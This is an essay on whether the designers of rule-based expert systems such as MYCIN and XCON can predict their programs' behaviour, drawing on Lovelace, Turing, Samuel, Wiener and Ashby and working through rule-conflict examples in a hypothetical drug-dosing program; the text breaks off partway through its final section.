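# Can the Designer of an Expert System Predict Its Unpredictability?

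## What it means to predict a machine

An expert system is a computer program that reaches a specialist's conclusions by applying if-then rules to the facts of a case. Researchers at Stanford University built two of the best-known early ones. DENDRAL (mid-1960s) worked out the structure of organic molecules, and MYCIN (1972) advised physicians on which drugs to give patients with bacterial infections. Newell, in his *Foreword* to the MYCIN team's collected papers, called MYCIN the granddaddy of expert systems, though he thought its builders would give that title to DENDRAL.

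The designer of such a program (whoever specifies it, whether she writes the rules or the code that runs them) seems well placed to predict what it will do. She chose every rule and fixed what the program may do, which in MYCIN's case was little more than print questions, advice and explanations. Since everything in the program came from her, it seems that none of its output could surprise her. Ada Lovelace made a similar claim about Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, and people still quote it.

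*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* attributes part of the project's early success to a quick prototype, which showed two physicians, Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline, the consequences of the rules they had stated at each meeting. Presumably they had not already worked out those consequences. The remark describes a convenient way of working and doesn't count wrong guesses, but it suggests that someone can write a rule without knowing what it will lead to.

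### How an expert system works

MYCIN had two main parts. The knowledge base held the rules, 200 of them in 1975 and about 500 by 1978. The inference engine was the code that applied those rules to a patient. A separate store held facts about the patient, each with a certainty factor from -1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, Van Melle prints a typical rule, RULE036. If an organism is gram-negative (it does not hold a standard laboratory dye), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is suggestive evidence, at .6, that it is bacteroides. Shortliffe gives two rules that can apply next in *Details of the Consultation System*. RULE060 lists drugs for bacteroides: clindamycin and chloramphenicol at .99 each, erythromycin at .57, tetracycline at .28 and carbenicillin at .27. RULE145 excludes five drugs, including clindamycin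 and erythromycin, when the patient has meningitis.

Suppose a patient has meningitis and the laboratory reports a gram-negative anaerobic rod. RULE036 makes bacteroides a candidate, RULE060 lists five drugs for it, and RULE145 removes two of them. One of the two is clindamycin, which was tied with chloramphenicol at the top of the list, so chloramphenicol is now the only first choice. The link between an anaerobic rod and chloramphenicol in meningitis appears only when the three rules run together, because none of them contains it.

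A designer looking at only these three rules would see all this in a minute. With 500 rules it is much harder, because many other rules may apply to the same patient. Some add evidence about the organism's identity, and others add organisms that the treatment has to cover. In van Melle's sample consultation, the program identified four candidate organisms and recommended one drug, gentamicin, to cover them all. The builders could not express the whole procedure for the final choice of drug as rules, so they wrote part of it as an ordinary algorithm.

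The engine works backwards through a chain of rules. It starts from a goal rule, whose first condition is that some organism requires therapy, and looks up the rules whose conclusions bear on that condition. Those rules have their own conditions, which lead to further rules, until the engine needs a fact that no rule can supply, such as the site a culture came from. Then it prints a question for the physician. For facts that a laboratory normally reports, it prints the question first and uses rules only if the physician can't answer. Shortliffe stresses that the engine builds the chain anew for each patient, depending on the answers.

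Often more than one rule applies at once, and the engine must choose between them. Davis and King call this by its usual name, conflict resolution, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*. Course slides from the University at Buffalo list several policies, such as preferring the rule with the more specific conditions, preferring the rule that matches the newest data, and never firing the same rule twice on the same facts. OPS-5, a language for writing rule-based programs, uses the last two, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Conflict Resolution*. Such a policy affects what the program does but doesn't appear in any rule. Davis and King point out that if the engine takes rules in order, a rule late in the list may be sound only because earlier rules have already dealt with the exceptions, and often nothing in the rule's text shows this.

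MYCIN mostly avoided choosing among rules. Few of its rules were certain, so the engine tried every rule that bore on a question and pooled the evidence. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* describes the exception, which was that when a rule or chain of rules gave an answer with a certainty of 1, the engine ignored the alternatives. The physicians who supplied the rules therefore did not have to worry about the order of the rules. But the order still affected the sequence of questions on the terminal, and physicians who used the program complained that the sequence was unfamiliar. The builders responded by adding a set of standard questions that came up as soon as a new culture or organism entered the consultation.

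Davis and King write that, even for very simple tasks, the overall behaviour of a rule-based program "may not be at all evident from a simple review of its rules." They explain that rules, unlike the parts of an ordinary program, do not call one another. Each rule changes a shared store of facts, and any other rule may respond to the change. Their example is adding two single digits, which takes an ordinary procedure five short lines that anyone can follow. The rule-based version also has five rules, but these record their results by writing new rules, so after adding 4 and 2 the program has seven more rules than it started with.

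Van Melle sounds more relaxed. He sees an advantage in rules because a designer can add, delete or change one "without drastically affecting the overall performance of the system." I don't think the two accounts conflict.

A designer can correctly predict that one new rule will leave the program about as good as before, yet be unable to say which patients will get different advice.

### Determinism and predictability

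MYCIN is deterministic, meaning that its present state and its inputs fix its next state. Given the same rules and the same answers to its questions, it prints the same advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines determinism for the whole world, which is deterministic if the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes how things go from then on.

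Early in the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could analyse all of it. This intelligence, which later writers named Laplace's demon, would see the future as plainly as the past. The idea makes determinism and predictability look like the same thing, and Karl Popper even defined determinism by predictability in a 1982 book.

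The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates determinism, which concerns what follows from what, from predictability, which concerns what someone can work out. It holds that for human beings and other finite predictors, the two are "simply not logically connected at all." That may be a little strong as a guide to practice, since determinism is the reason a second run of MYCIN can stand in for the first. But neither guarantees the other. In a chaotic system, a tiny initial difference grows into a large one, so a forecaster whose measurements are slightly off can fail to predict the system even though it follows exact laws. Conversely, a device that tosses a truly random fair coin a million times is not deterministic, yet anyone can predict with great confidence that between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent of the tosses will come up heads.

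Laplace's demon knows the laws of nature and the state of the universe, and can calculate without limit. The designer of a medical expert system knows its laws more securely than any physicist knows nature's, because she wrote them. But she does not know the state, because the patient has not arrived yet, and she can calculate only as fast as a person. In 1975 MYCIN had 65 clinical parameters, such as the site of a culture or whether the patient has a fever. If these were independent yes-or-no values, they would allow 2^65 combinations, about 37 billion billion. The true figure is different, because some parameters have many possible values and others follow from the rest, but she clearly cannot check every case.

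Calling a machine predictable means little without specifying who is predicting it, what that person knows, and what time and tools she has. A physician who has never seen MYCIN's rules can foresee less than a designer who has an afternoon to study a printout of them. If the designer also has a copy of the program and the patient's answers, she can get every case right by running the copy. It is doubtful that this counts as foresight, because she too learns the result by waiting for the output.

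MYCIN's builders relied on something like this. They stored the details of past cases so that they could rerun them after changing the rules and check the results on cases the program used to handle well. They also began to record who had written each rule as more experts joined the project. The designer was by then several people, and the knowledge that Laplace imagined in one intelligence was divided among them. Computability theory sets harder limits, since some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single method answers them correctly for every program. But a designer with 500 rules can run out of time long before she reaches those limits.

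### Three levels of prediction

Predictions about a machine also differ in their subject. An act-level prediction is about which action the system will take in a particular case, for example that MYCIN will recommend gentamicin for this patient. A property-level prediction is about a feature that all of the system's behaviour will have, for example that it will never recommend a drug outside a given list. A second-order prediction is about where, how often or in what way the predictor's own forecasts will fail.

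Predicting a machine at one of these levels does not guarantee predicting it at another, as a music player on shuffle shows. Suppose the player holds twenty songs and plays each once before repeating any. It takes the order from a fixed formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a scrambled-looking sequence, so the player is fully deterministic.

Consider a listener who knows the no-repeat rule but not the seed. Her property-level prediction, that no song will come round twice in the first twenty, is certain to be right. Her act-level predictions are poor, and her guess at the opening song has one chance in twenty. Yet she can say a good deal about her own errors. When k songs remain, a guess among them is right with probability 1/k, so over the whole playlist she should expect

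1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6

correct guesses. She will miss about sixteen songs out of twenty, and most of the hits will come near the end, where the last song is a certainty. This estimate does depend on the shuffle being even. If the player secretly favours newly added songs, the no-repeat rule still holds but her estimate of her own errors may be wrong.

Her brother has never read the manual. The player happens to start from the same seed every time he switches it on, and he has memorized the order, so he always names the next song correctly. But he has heard only one ordering, so he cannot tell whether the player would avoid repeats in a different one. When a software update changes the seed, he will probably be wrong from the first song, and he could not have foreseen this from his past successes. An engineer with the formula and the new seed could have predicted the whole order.

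The same gaps appear in MYCIN. RULE145 lets the designer make a property-level prediction that the program will not recommend clindamycin for a patient it has definitely diagnosed with meningitis, as long as the code that picks the drugs applies the exclusion. She can predict this without knowing anything about future patients. To predict what the program *will* recommend, she needs the patient's details and has to work through the rules.

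The builders' second-order predictions were much vaguer. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, an early working program let them design in response to real problems instead of trying to imagine those problems entirely in advance. They chose a programming language that made rapid changes easy. In effect, they sensibly predicted that there would be surprises, but not which rule or patient would produce them.

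One question is whether a designer can know beforehand where, how often and in what way her predictions will be wrong. Another is whether a machine is unpredictable in the same way as a person. Colleagues and chess opponents also surprise us, but nobody programmed them. It is unclear whether writing a machine's rules gives its designer a different kind of ignorance about what it will do, or only less of the ordinary kind.

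## Whether a machine can do only what its designer put into it

Lovelace made her claim about the Analytical Engine in her translator's notes. Babbage lectured on the engine in Turin in 1840, and the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account of the lectures in French in 1842. Lovelace's English translation appeared in 1843 as Menabrea and Lovelace's *Sketch of the Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage*, with long notes that she wrote in close collaboration with Babbage. Babbage never completed the engine, so she was describing what it could do if someone built it.

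In Note A, Ada Lovelace suggests that the Analytical Engine might compose music of any complexity if someone could express the relations between musical sounds in the engine's terms. In Note G, she warns against exaggerating the engine's powers, writing that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." *Defining Computer Art* (2020) interprets her as saying the engine could arrange music but not originate anything. However, her own verb in Note A is "compose", and she apparently saw no conflict between composing a piece and originating nothing.

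Lovelace's remark entered the modern debate through Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer who disliked the phrase "electronic brain". *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) recounts that he told the *Times* that computers do precisely what their operators instruct them to do, and that he quoted Lovelace in a 1949 book to support this view. But Hartree left open whether someone might one day build a machine that learns. The mathematician Alan Turing, who had been arguing with him since 1946, agreed with him on that point and addressed the rest of the argument.

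### Orders and their consequences

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) considers several versions of Lovelace's objection, including that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing prefers the version that a machine can never take us by surprise, because he can test it against experience. He reports that machines surprise him very often, and explains that he doesn't calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculates in a hurry. For example, he might assume that the voltage at one point in a circuit is the same as at another, forget that he assumed it, and be surprised when he runs the experiment.

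An opponent can reply that the machine surprised Turing only because he was careless, and that a more careful person would have checked the voltage. Turing expects a related complaint, that the surprise comes from a creative act in his own mind, so the machine deserves no credit for it. He answers that finding anything surprising takes such an act, whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. This is a fair answer to that complaint, but it doesn't address the objection that a more careful person would not have been surprised.

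His better argument comes a few lines later. He thinks people deny that machines can surprise us because they assume that when a mind takes in a fact, all the consequences of that fact spring into the mind at the same moment. He calls this a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone. Logicians now call the assumption logical omniscience. Writing K(p) for "she knows that p", it is the principle that

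if K(p), and p entails q, then K(q).

No real person satisfies this condition. Turing gives a good counterexample elsewhere in the paper, when he discusses search methods. The problem is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Only 81 fits, and finding it requires no further facts, but hardly anyone who reads the description knows the answer straight away.

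For an expert system, p is the rules together with the facts of a case, and q is what the program will print. The designer of MYCIN could know every rule, and have the patient's chart in front of her, and still not know which drug the program would recommend. Being careful would help her only as far as her time allowed. A designer can therefore be surprised even when all her premises are right. Turing's voltage example doesn't show this, because he had a premise wrong there.

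The next year Turing returned to Lovelace in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk for BBC radio. She had written that the engine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform, and Turing says it is tempting to read this as meaning that it can do *only* what we know how to order. He agrees that a machine does only what we order it to do, because anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he says we can give orders without knowing what their consequences will be. He compares this to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the planter understands germination.

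Turing goes further and says that if a program does something interesting that its designer did not anticipate, he is "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". He resists the claim that all the originality is the designer's. This doesn't follow from the point about orders, which shows only that a designer may fail to foresee what her own instructions lead to. Whether the machine originated anything depends on what "originated" means, and one could accept everything Turing says about seeds and still apply the word only to people.

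Turing also thought that Lovelace had described the ordinary use of computers very well. For a normal calculation, a mathematician plans the whole procedure in advance, and the less doubt there is about what will happen, the happier he is. Turing compares this to planning a military operation. He also saw nothing mysterious in the machine itself, since anyone with the complete table of its states and its inputs could in principle predict everything it would do. He considered this closer to practicable than Laplace's prediction of the universe, because small errors do not grow in the same way, although the Manchester computer he worked with had about 10^50,000 possible states.

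He argued that the dictum fits worst when people teach a machine instead of planning each step for it. The teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside the machine, but may still be able "to some extent to predict" what it does. MYCIN falls somewhere between a planned calculation and a taught machine, because its designers planned every rule but not the individual consultations.

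### Samuel against Wiener

The dispute resumed in 1960 in the journal *Science*. In May, Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Arthur Samuel replied in September. Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a checkers program that improved with practice. Wiener's main example was IBM's checkers machines, so he was probably describing Samuel's work.

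Wiener wanted to dispel the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. In his experience, people drew from it the comforting conclusion that a machine made by man must always remain subject to man. Samuel defended the idea. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He holds that the intentions a machine seems to have are either the designer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the designer specified.

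A learning program looks like the hardest case for Samuel's position, so it is the best test of it. In Wiener's description, the program scores each possible move by several factors, such as the value of the pieces it would gain or lose, their command of the board and their mobility, and gives each factor a numerical weight. From time to time it stops playing and uses the record of past games to calculate which weights would have gone best with winning. It then plays on with the new weights, so after some hours it is using numbers that nobody typed in.

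Samuel can say that every one of these numbers came from a rule the designer wrote. She decided which factors the program would weigh, and she told it how to revise the weights to favour winning. If it now seems to want to keep its pieces mobile, that "want" derives from her wish that it should win, and one could check the derivation line by line. Turing had similarly written that a learning machine's rules of operation never change, and that learning alters a set of humbler, temporary rules underneath them. He suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. On this view, the program never does anything without an instruction on how to proceed. The argument still holds when the program surprises its designer, because she has merely not followed the derivation to the end. It also holds when she loses to the program at checkers, because it doesn't require her to play as well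 as the program does.

Wiener's argument is largely about time. He reports that after 10 to 20 hours of play, the learning machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them, and he concludes that the programmer no longer has completely effective control of them. He grants that we may never build a machine whose behaviour we can't understand "sooner or later", but understanding what it did may take as long as the machine took to do it, or years, or generations. By then the task is over, so criticism of the machine may come too late to be useful.

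In his example, someone programs an automatic bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it fills the warehouse with bottles that nobody will buy. The owner may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the designer then reviews the program, she will find the cause in her own instruction to maximise output, where Samuel said it would be, but six months too late.

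For much of the exchange, Samuel and Wiener did not contradict each other, because "Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean two things. It can mean that every output originates in the program and its inputs, or that whoever supplied them knew, or could easily have known, what would come out. Samuel's argument supports the first claim, while Wiener's evidence counts against the second. Wiener's machines could be as surprising and as fast as he says even if all their moves originated in the program and its inputs, as Samuel argued.

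Wiener and Samuel do disagree in two places. Wiener says that the checkers machines show originality, in their tactics and even in the weights they settle on, which Samuel's principle rules out. They also disagree about intentions. Samuel holds that the machine's apparent intentions belong to its designer, while Wiener thinks that automatic programming deprives her of an effective understanding of "what the real tactical intentions of many of its operations may be". If both are right, a designer can have intentions that she doesn't know about and might not recognise if shown them, which is a strange use of the word. It would be more natural to say that she intended the program to win, and that sacrificing a piece on the tenth move was a consequence of her instructions that she did not intend or expect. A person can accept Samuel's whole account of where the machine's behaviour comes from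 and reject only the word "intentions", so his claim that anyone who disagrees with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion seems too narrow.

Wiener had once been closer to Samuel's side. *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments Samuel wrote in 1981, quotes Wiener as saying in 1952 that the dangers of the machine were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings." Samuel thought that the older Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation, and that events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Even if unforeseen behaviour had done less harm than Wiener feared, designers might still fail to foresee much of what their machines do.

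Samuel's formula also leaves open who puts things into the machine. A checkers program that learns from its games takes in moves from its opponents. If "what has been put in" includes those moves, the principle holds, but it no longer implies that everything comes from the designer. If the phrase covers only what the designer supplied, the principle is false for any machine that learns from somebody else.

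### Ashby's chess machine

*Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?* (1952), by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, argues that it can. His machine varies its way of playing at random, tries the variations out in games, and keeps those that bring good results. The designer supplies the random source and the test, but not the good moves, which she may not know.

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) had already said two years earlier that a machine might beat its maker, and added that a designer who was annoyed enough by this could easily weaken the machine's play. Ashby challenged a broader claim, that a thing cannot contain more design than its designer put into it. The argument from design, a traditional argument for the existence of God, relies on this premise. According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence,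 Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter that collects several of Ashby's papers, he replied that a machine that can use information from its own experience can come to show more design than its designer gave it. Its true designer is then the combination of its builder and the environment that sends it information.

The same chapter reprints a 1956 paper, *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, in which Ashby answers the objection that a designer's device "can select only what he has made it to select". Ashby points out that a stoker can keep a whole factory running, because he does a little work to bring coal to the furnace and the coal supplies the rest. A medieval engineer, he says, knew that a man could get no more work out of a machine than he put in, and would have concluded that no machine could amplify a man's power. Ashby thinks selection can also happen in two stages, as when a gardener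 chooses a sieve and the sieve separates the stones from the soil.

He measures it. Suppose he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green settles one yes-or-no question, which is one bit of selection. That one-bit choice then causes his secretary to pick out Green's number from the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits.

Ashby had also built a device on this principle, the homeostat. It had four boxes of electrical parts that acted on one another, each with a needle. Until the needles were stable at their central positions, the device kept changing its own settings, drawing new ones from about 300,000 combinations that Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Ashby could not have predicted which settings would stabilise the needles. But he could say in advance that if the device came to rest at all, its needles would be central,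 because he had built it to have no other resting state.

The engineer Julian Bigelow objected that randomness adds no information. If the designer doesn't know how to play better chess, it is hard to see how putting a stream of random numbers inside the machine could help. Bigelow is plainly right about randomness, and Ashby agrees in a later essay, *What Is an Intelligent Machine?*, where he writes that neither a person nor a computer can select better than chance without receiving and processing information. The secretary got the 15.6 bits from the telephone directory, and would almost certainly have reached the wrong house by rolling dice instead.

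If the chess machine improves, then, the information has to come from the results of its games. Suppose random variation has produced two ways of judging a position, A and B, and the designer cannot tell which is better. Against a certain opponent, A would win 60 per cent of games and B 40 per cent. If the machine plays 100 games with each and keeps whichever wins more, it will keep A more than 99 per cent of the time. If someone replaced the real results with coin tosses, it would keep A about half the time.

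A machine that learns only from wins and losses gains information slowly, because each result carries at most one bit. Turing noticed the same limit in teaching: if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. Picking out the best of a million equally promising ways to play takes about 20 bits, so the machine would need at least 20 games even if luck never affected the results, and a real machine would need far more.

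Whether the designer lacked this information beforehand depends on the opponent. If the machine plays against people, its results contain facts about how they play, which were not in her program. If it plays against a copy of itself and draws its variations from a fixed formula instead of a truly random source, every game follows from the program and the rules of chess, both of which she knew. She still learns a lot from the results because she is not logically omniscient, just as a reader of Turing's puzzle learns that the number is 81. In both cases the machine can end up playing moves that she could not have found, and so could not have predicted, at the board.

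Samuel could accept nearly all of this. The designer chose the test, and Ashby himself says that she has ultimately, "in a sense", selected whatever passes it. But she did not know what would pass when she chose the test.

### Originality and surprise

All these arguments treat surprise as evidence against Lovelace. The philosopher Sylvie Delacroix thinks Turing was wrong to do so. Her *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021) points out that Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and that originating something is neither necessary nor sufficient for surprising someone. A rainbow can surprise a person although nobody tried to be original in making it, and a friend who always proves new theorems can prove another without surprising anyone.

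Delacroix calls a surprise trivial when it arises only because people can store and process a limited amount of information, as with Turing's hurried calculations. A non-trivial surprise makes people question how they understand themselves or the world. Her example is move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. No expert had anticipated the move's value, and it forced experts to reconsider their strategic assumptions. But she denies that AlphaGo originated anything. It chose one legal move from a space of possibilities that she puts at something like 10^170, and the experts recognized what the move meant. In her account, originating something requires understanding shared expectations well enough to challenge them and still make sense to other people.

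This is a convincing reading of Lovelace. Turing did change the subject, although he did so openly, calling the claim about surprise a "better variant" of the objection. The same change is still common. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) finds a Lovelace-type assumption in current arguments that AI cannot interpret interviews and similar material. Following Turing, it proposes asking instead whether a system produces novel, informative and useful insights, which is also a question about how the output strikes the people who receive it.

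Turing did, though, change to the right subject for anyone who wants to know what a designer can predict. Even if Lovelace was correct that the engine originates nothing, its output could still be impossible to foresee. Trivial surprises, which Delacroix says are "neither here nor there" when the issue is whether machines think, matter a good deal for prediction. A physician who gets an unexpected drug recommendation has the same problem whether or not it changes anyone's view of medicine.

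Her distinction is also useful here because it separates surprises by how much the designer has to reconsider. After a trivial surprise, the designer can correct one forecast and keep her general picture of the machine, but a non-trivial one forces her to doubt that picture and the other forecasts she has drawn from it.

### Surprise in someone who knows the design

A machine can easily surprise someone who knows nothing about it. Turing describes a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. When given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. This shows how little an outsider can learn by watching, but not whether someone who has read the program could predict its replies.

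Researchers in artificial life, who build systems that imitate living things, have proposed a test that rules outsiders out. Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, use it to decide when a system's behaviour counts as emergent. The test has three conditions:

- **Design.** The designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its parts in some language, L1.
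- **Observation.** An observer who is fully aware of the design describes what the whole system does over time in another language, L2.
- **Surprise.** The causal link between the interactions in L1 and the behaviour in L2 is not obvious to this observer, who is therefore surprised.

The designer and the observer can be the same person. Ronald and Sipper admit that people are easily surprised, so they give weight to how long the surprise lasts. This depends on how hard the observer must work to get from one description to the other.

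MYCIN's advice about bacteroides would probably fail this test. Its rules and its advice are both about organisms and drugs, so L1 and L2 largely overlap. Any surprise at seeing chloramphenicol recommended ends once the designer has traced three rules, though a consultation that drew on dozens of rules might puzzle her for an afternoon. A neural network, which classifies patterns by passing numbers through many connected units, passes the test easily. L1 consists of connections and numerical weights, while L2 consists of input patterns and output classes. The observer can read every weight and still be unable to fully explain why the network classifies a new pattern correctly.

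This surprise differs from Turing's, which came from expecting one result and getting another. The observer of the neural network may have expected exactly what she sees but be unable to explain it. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise" and compare it to planning one's own surprise party. They reserve "surprising surprise" for events that take the observer completely aback, and they say that engineers in older fields, who have reliable theories of what they build, aim for no surprise at all.

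They illustrate the difference with an invented story. An engineer builds a face scanner for a city hall using a neural network, and in her laboratory it recognises 98.5 per cent of faces. She can't say why it works, but she relies on that figure. On the scanner's first day at the building's entrance, it recognises 2.3 per cent. She eventually finds that the lighting is different there. That explanation is in L2, the language of inputs and outputs, and she has no idea how to restate it in terms of weights and connections. She can only retrain the scanner at the entrance and measure it again, which will give her a figure she can rely on while the lighting stays the same.

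## Why limiting a system's choices does not reveal what it will do

The engineer of the face scanner could not explain its answers and could only measure how often they were right. A designer who writes rules by hand can also limit what the program is able to do. If she permits only a few actions and each is safe, it may not seem to matter much that she can't predict which one the program will choose.

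Suppose the designer writes a program that doses a drug for hospital patients. Every morning a nurse enters 12 yes-or-no findings about a patient, such as whether the infection is severe, and the program recommends 0, 2, 5 or 10 mg for the day. These four doses are its option set, meaning the actions it can take at a given step. Even if she has written the rules badly, the designer can be certain the program will never recommend more than 10 mg, because the code that prints the dose can print only these four numbers.

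She can infer very little from this limit about the dose any patient will get. Twelve yes-or-no findings give 2^12 = 4,096 possible cases, and a program could assign any of the four doses to each case. The number of different programs that stay within the limit is therefore 4^4,096, which has 2,467 digits. They include one that gives every patient 10 mg and one that never gives the drug.

### Which dose in which case

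The designer knows which of these programs she has, in the sense that she wrote its rules. In ordinary expert systems, according to Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, most of the interesting behaviour comes from knowledge that experts have stated and that the knowledge base holds explicitly. It is natural to think that she only has to read it. Suppose three of the rules are these:

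- Rule 1: if the infection is severe, give 5 mg.
- Rule 2: if the infection is severe and the kidneys are weak, give 2 mg.
- Rule 3: if the infection is severe and the strain is resistant, give 10 mg.

A patient with a severe infection and weak kidneys satisfies rules 1 and 2. The engine applies the more specific rule, which is rule 2, and recommends 2 mg, as the designer intended. A year later, a colleague adds rule 3, which works the same way for resistant strains.

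Suppose a patient has all three findings. Rules 2 and 3 both take priority over rule 1, but neither is a special case of the other. If the engine breaks such ties by choosing the rule that matches the newest finding, the dose depends on the order in which the nurse enters the findings. The screen shows 2 mg if she enters the kidney finding after the strain, and 10 mg if she enters it before. These three findings occur together in 512 of the 4,096 cases, so the order of entry determines the dose in one case out of eight, unless another rule changes the result.

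With a program this small, the designer can have a computer run all 4,096 cases and print a table. But if the computer always enters the findings in the same order, the table will show only one dose for each of the 512 cases, and she won't see the problem. Running every case in every possible order would take about two trillion runs. She could test for the problem with far fewer runs if she suspected that the order mattered, but then she would already have found it.

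The designer can work out from a new rule's text the largest number of cases it could affect. A rule with three conditions on the findings can change the dose in at most 512 cases, because it never applies in the others. This gets harder when a rule's conditions refer to conclusions that other rules reach, such as "the patient is at high risk", because she then has to know in which cases the other rules reach that conclusion.

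Even two rules can be enough to produce a result the designer did not intend. In *Anticipatory Artificial Intelligence*, Rovatsos introduces programming with a hotel safe that has three states: locked, unlocked and ringing the alarm. When someone enters the right code, one instruction in his short program unlocks a locked safe, and the next locks an unlocked one. Each is what a guest would want, but if a computer follows them literally and in order, the first unlocks the safe and the second immediately locks it again, so the guest never gets in. Rovatsos points out that the right code will not stop the alarm, but he does not mention this second problem. The program is only a teaching sketch, and he would surely have noticed the problem as soon as he ran it.

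### XCON at Digital Equipment

R1, an expert system used at the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, grew from a few hundred rules to several thousand. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began work on it in December 1978, and it later became known as XCON. Digital let customers choose components, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind. R1 took a customer's order, added whatever was missing, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together.

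In *The Formative Years*, McDermott estimates that R1 had on average three options at each of about 1,000 steps. If all these choices were independent, there would be 3^1,000 possible paths, or about 10^477. He adds that the engine's choice among applicable rules often made no difference, so many of these paths presumably led to the same result.

| Date | Rules | State of the program |
|---|---|---|
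| April 1979 | about 250 | Prototype that could configure simple orders |
| September 1979 | about 750 | Extended after experts reviewed its mistakes |
| June 1980 | about 500 | Rewritten in a newer version of its language |
| December 1980 | about 850 | New abilities and missing knowledge added |
| 1987 | 6,200 | In use for years, with a successor under way |

McDermott wrote the prototype himself, and he reports several forecasts that he got wrong. In spring 1979 he judged from the prototype's mistakes that it had about half the knowledge it needed. The rule base then tripled in five months, and he was somewhat surprised that special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. He had also expected R1 to propose an arrangement, test it, and correct any failure. Instead, R1 could nearly always recognise the right next step, and his team deleted about 100 testing rules in the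 rewrite.

People at Digital were also wrong about how accurate R1 would be. In autumn 1979 six experts checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. They expected that it would soon configure at least 90 per cent of orders correctly. But from May to December 1980, the factories sent in problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. McDermott's explanation is that R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

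The reports fell fairly evenly into five classes: wrong rules, missing rules, wrong descriptions of components, mistakes in the data typed in, and false alarms. If each report was about one problem, faults in the rules affected roughly 16 per cent of orders, and bad data affected about as many. Even someone who understood every rule perfectly would not have foreseen the errors in the data.

McDermott found adding to R1 more encouraging. Twice in 1980 the factories asked for abilities nobody had planned for, and both times his group added them with virtually no change to the existing rules. This fits van Melle's relaxed view of changing rules. But McDermott also thought that adding knowledge piece by piece was likely to make a rule base convoluted and harder for its maintainers to understand, and he expected R1 to need rewriting more than once.

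Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. They write that XCON performed satisfactorily but was increasingly difficult to change, and that Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) add in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. Digital's staff therefore divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. This presumably helped maintainers predict changes within their own modules, but helped less when a change affected someone else's.

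*Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, by Yen, Juang and MacGregor, argues that large rule bases are difficult to work with partly because designers usually don't specify each rule's function well. A maintainer may then be able to read exactly what a rule does without knowing what it is for. If a new rule changes the result for some unusual order, she can't easily tell whether the change is a correction or a mistake.

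The fact that a program is hard to change is only indirect evidence that people can't foresee the effects of a change, because making a dozen changes a day would be a lot of work even if every effect were obvious. But it would be surprising if a maintainer could usually work out how a new rule would interact with 6,200 others, many of which she had not written.

XCON was nevertheless a success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* puts its accuracy at 95 to 98 per cent and reports that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986. If that rate held, Digital could expect 20 to 50 errors in the next thousand orders but would not know which orders would contain them. McDermott had worried that some of the program's supporters did not realise that "R1 will always make mistakes". They thought of it as a program that somebody could finish, but he thought they should treat it like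 a human expert.

Rules can also produce better results together than the people who wrote them expect. Digital used a program called SID to design most of the logic gates in the processor of a later computer, the VAX 9000. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, some of the logic designers' rules contradicted others, and SID used general settings for speed and area to choose between them. The overall design was surprisingly better than the experts could have produced themselves.

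One response to these problems is to limit where a new rule can act. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes a method for maintaining medium to large rule bases in which a maintainer attaches each new rule as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer. The new rule can apply only where the old one did, so the maintainer knows in advance that the system's answers in all other cases will not change.

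### What the doses add up to

The dosing program's designer might check every line of her table and find every dose sensible, but she would have checked only single days. Over 30 days, the program can produce 4^30 (about 1.15 × 10^18) different sequences of doses.

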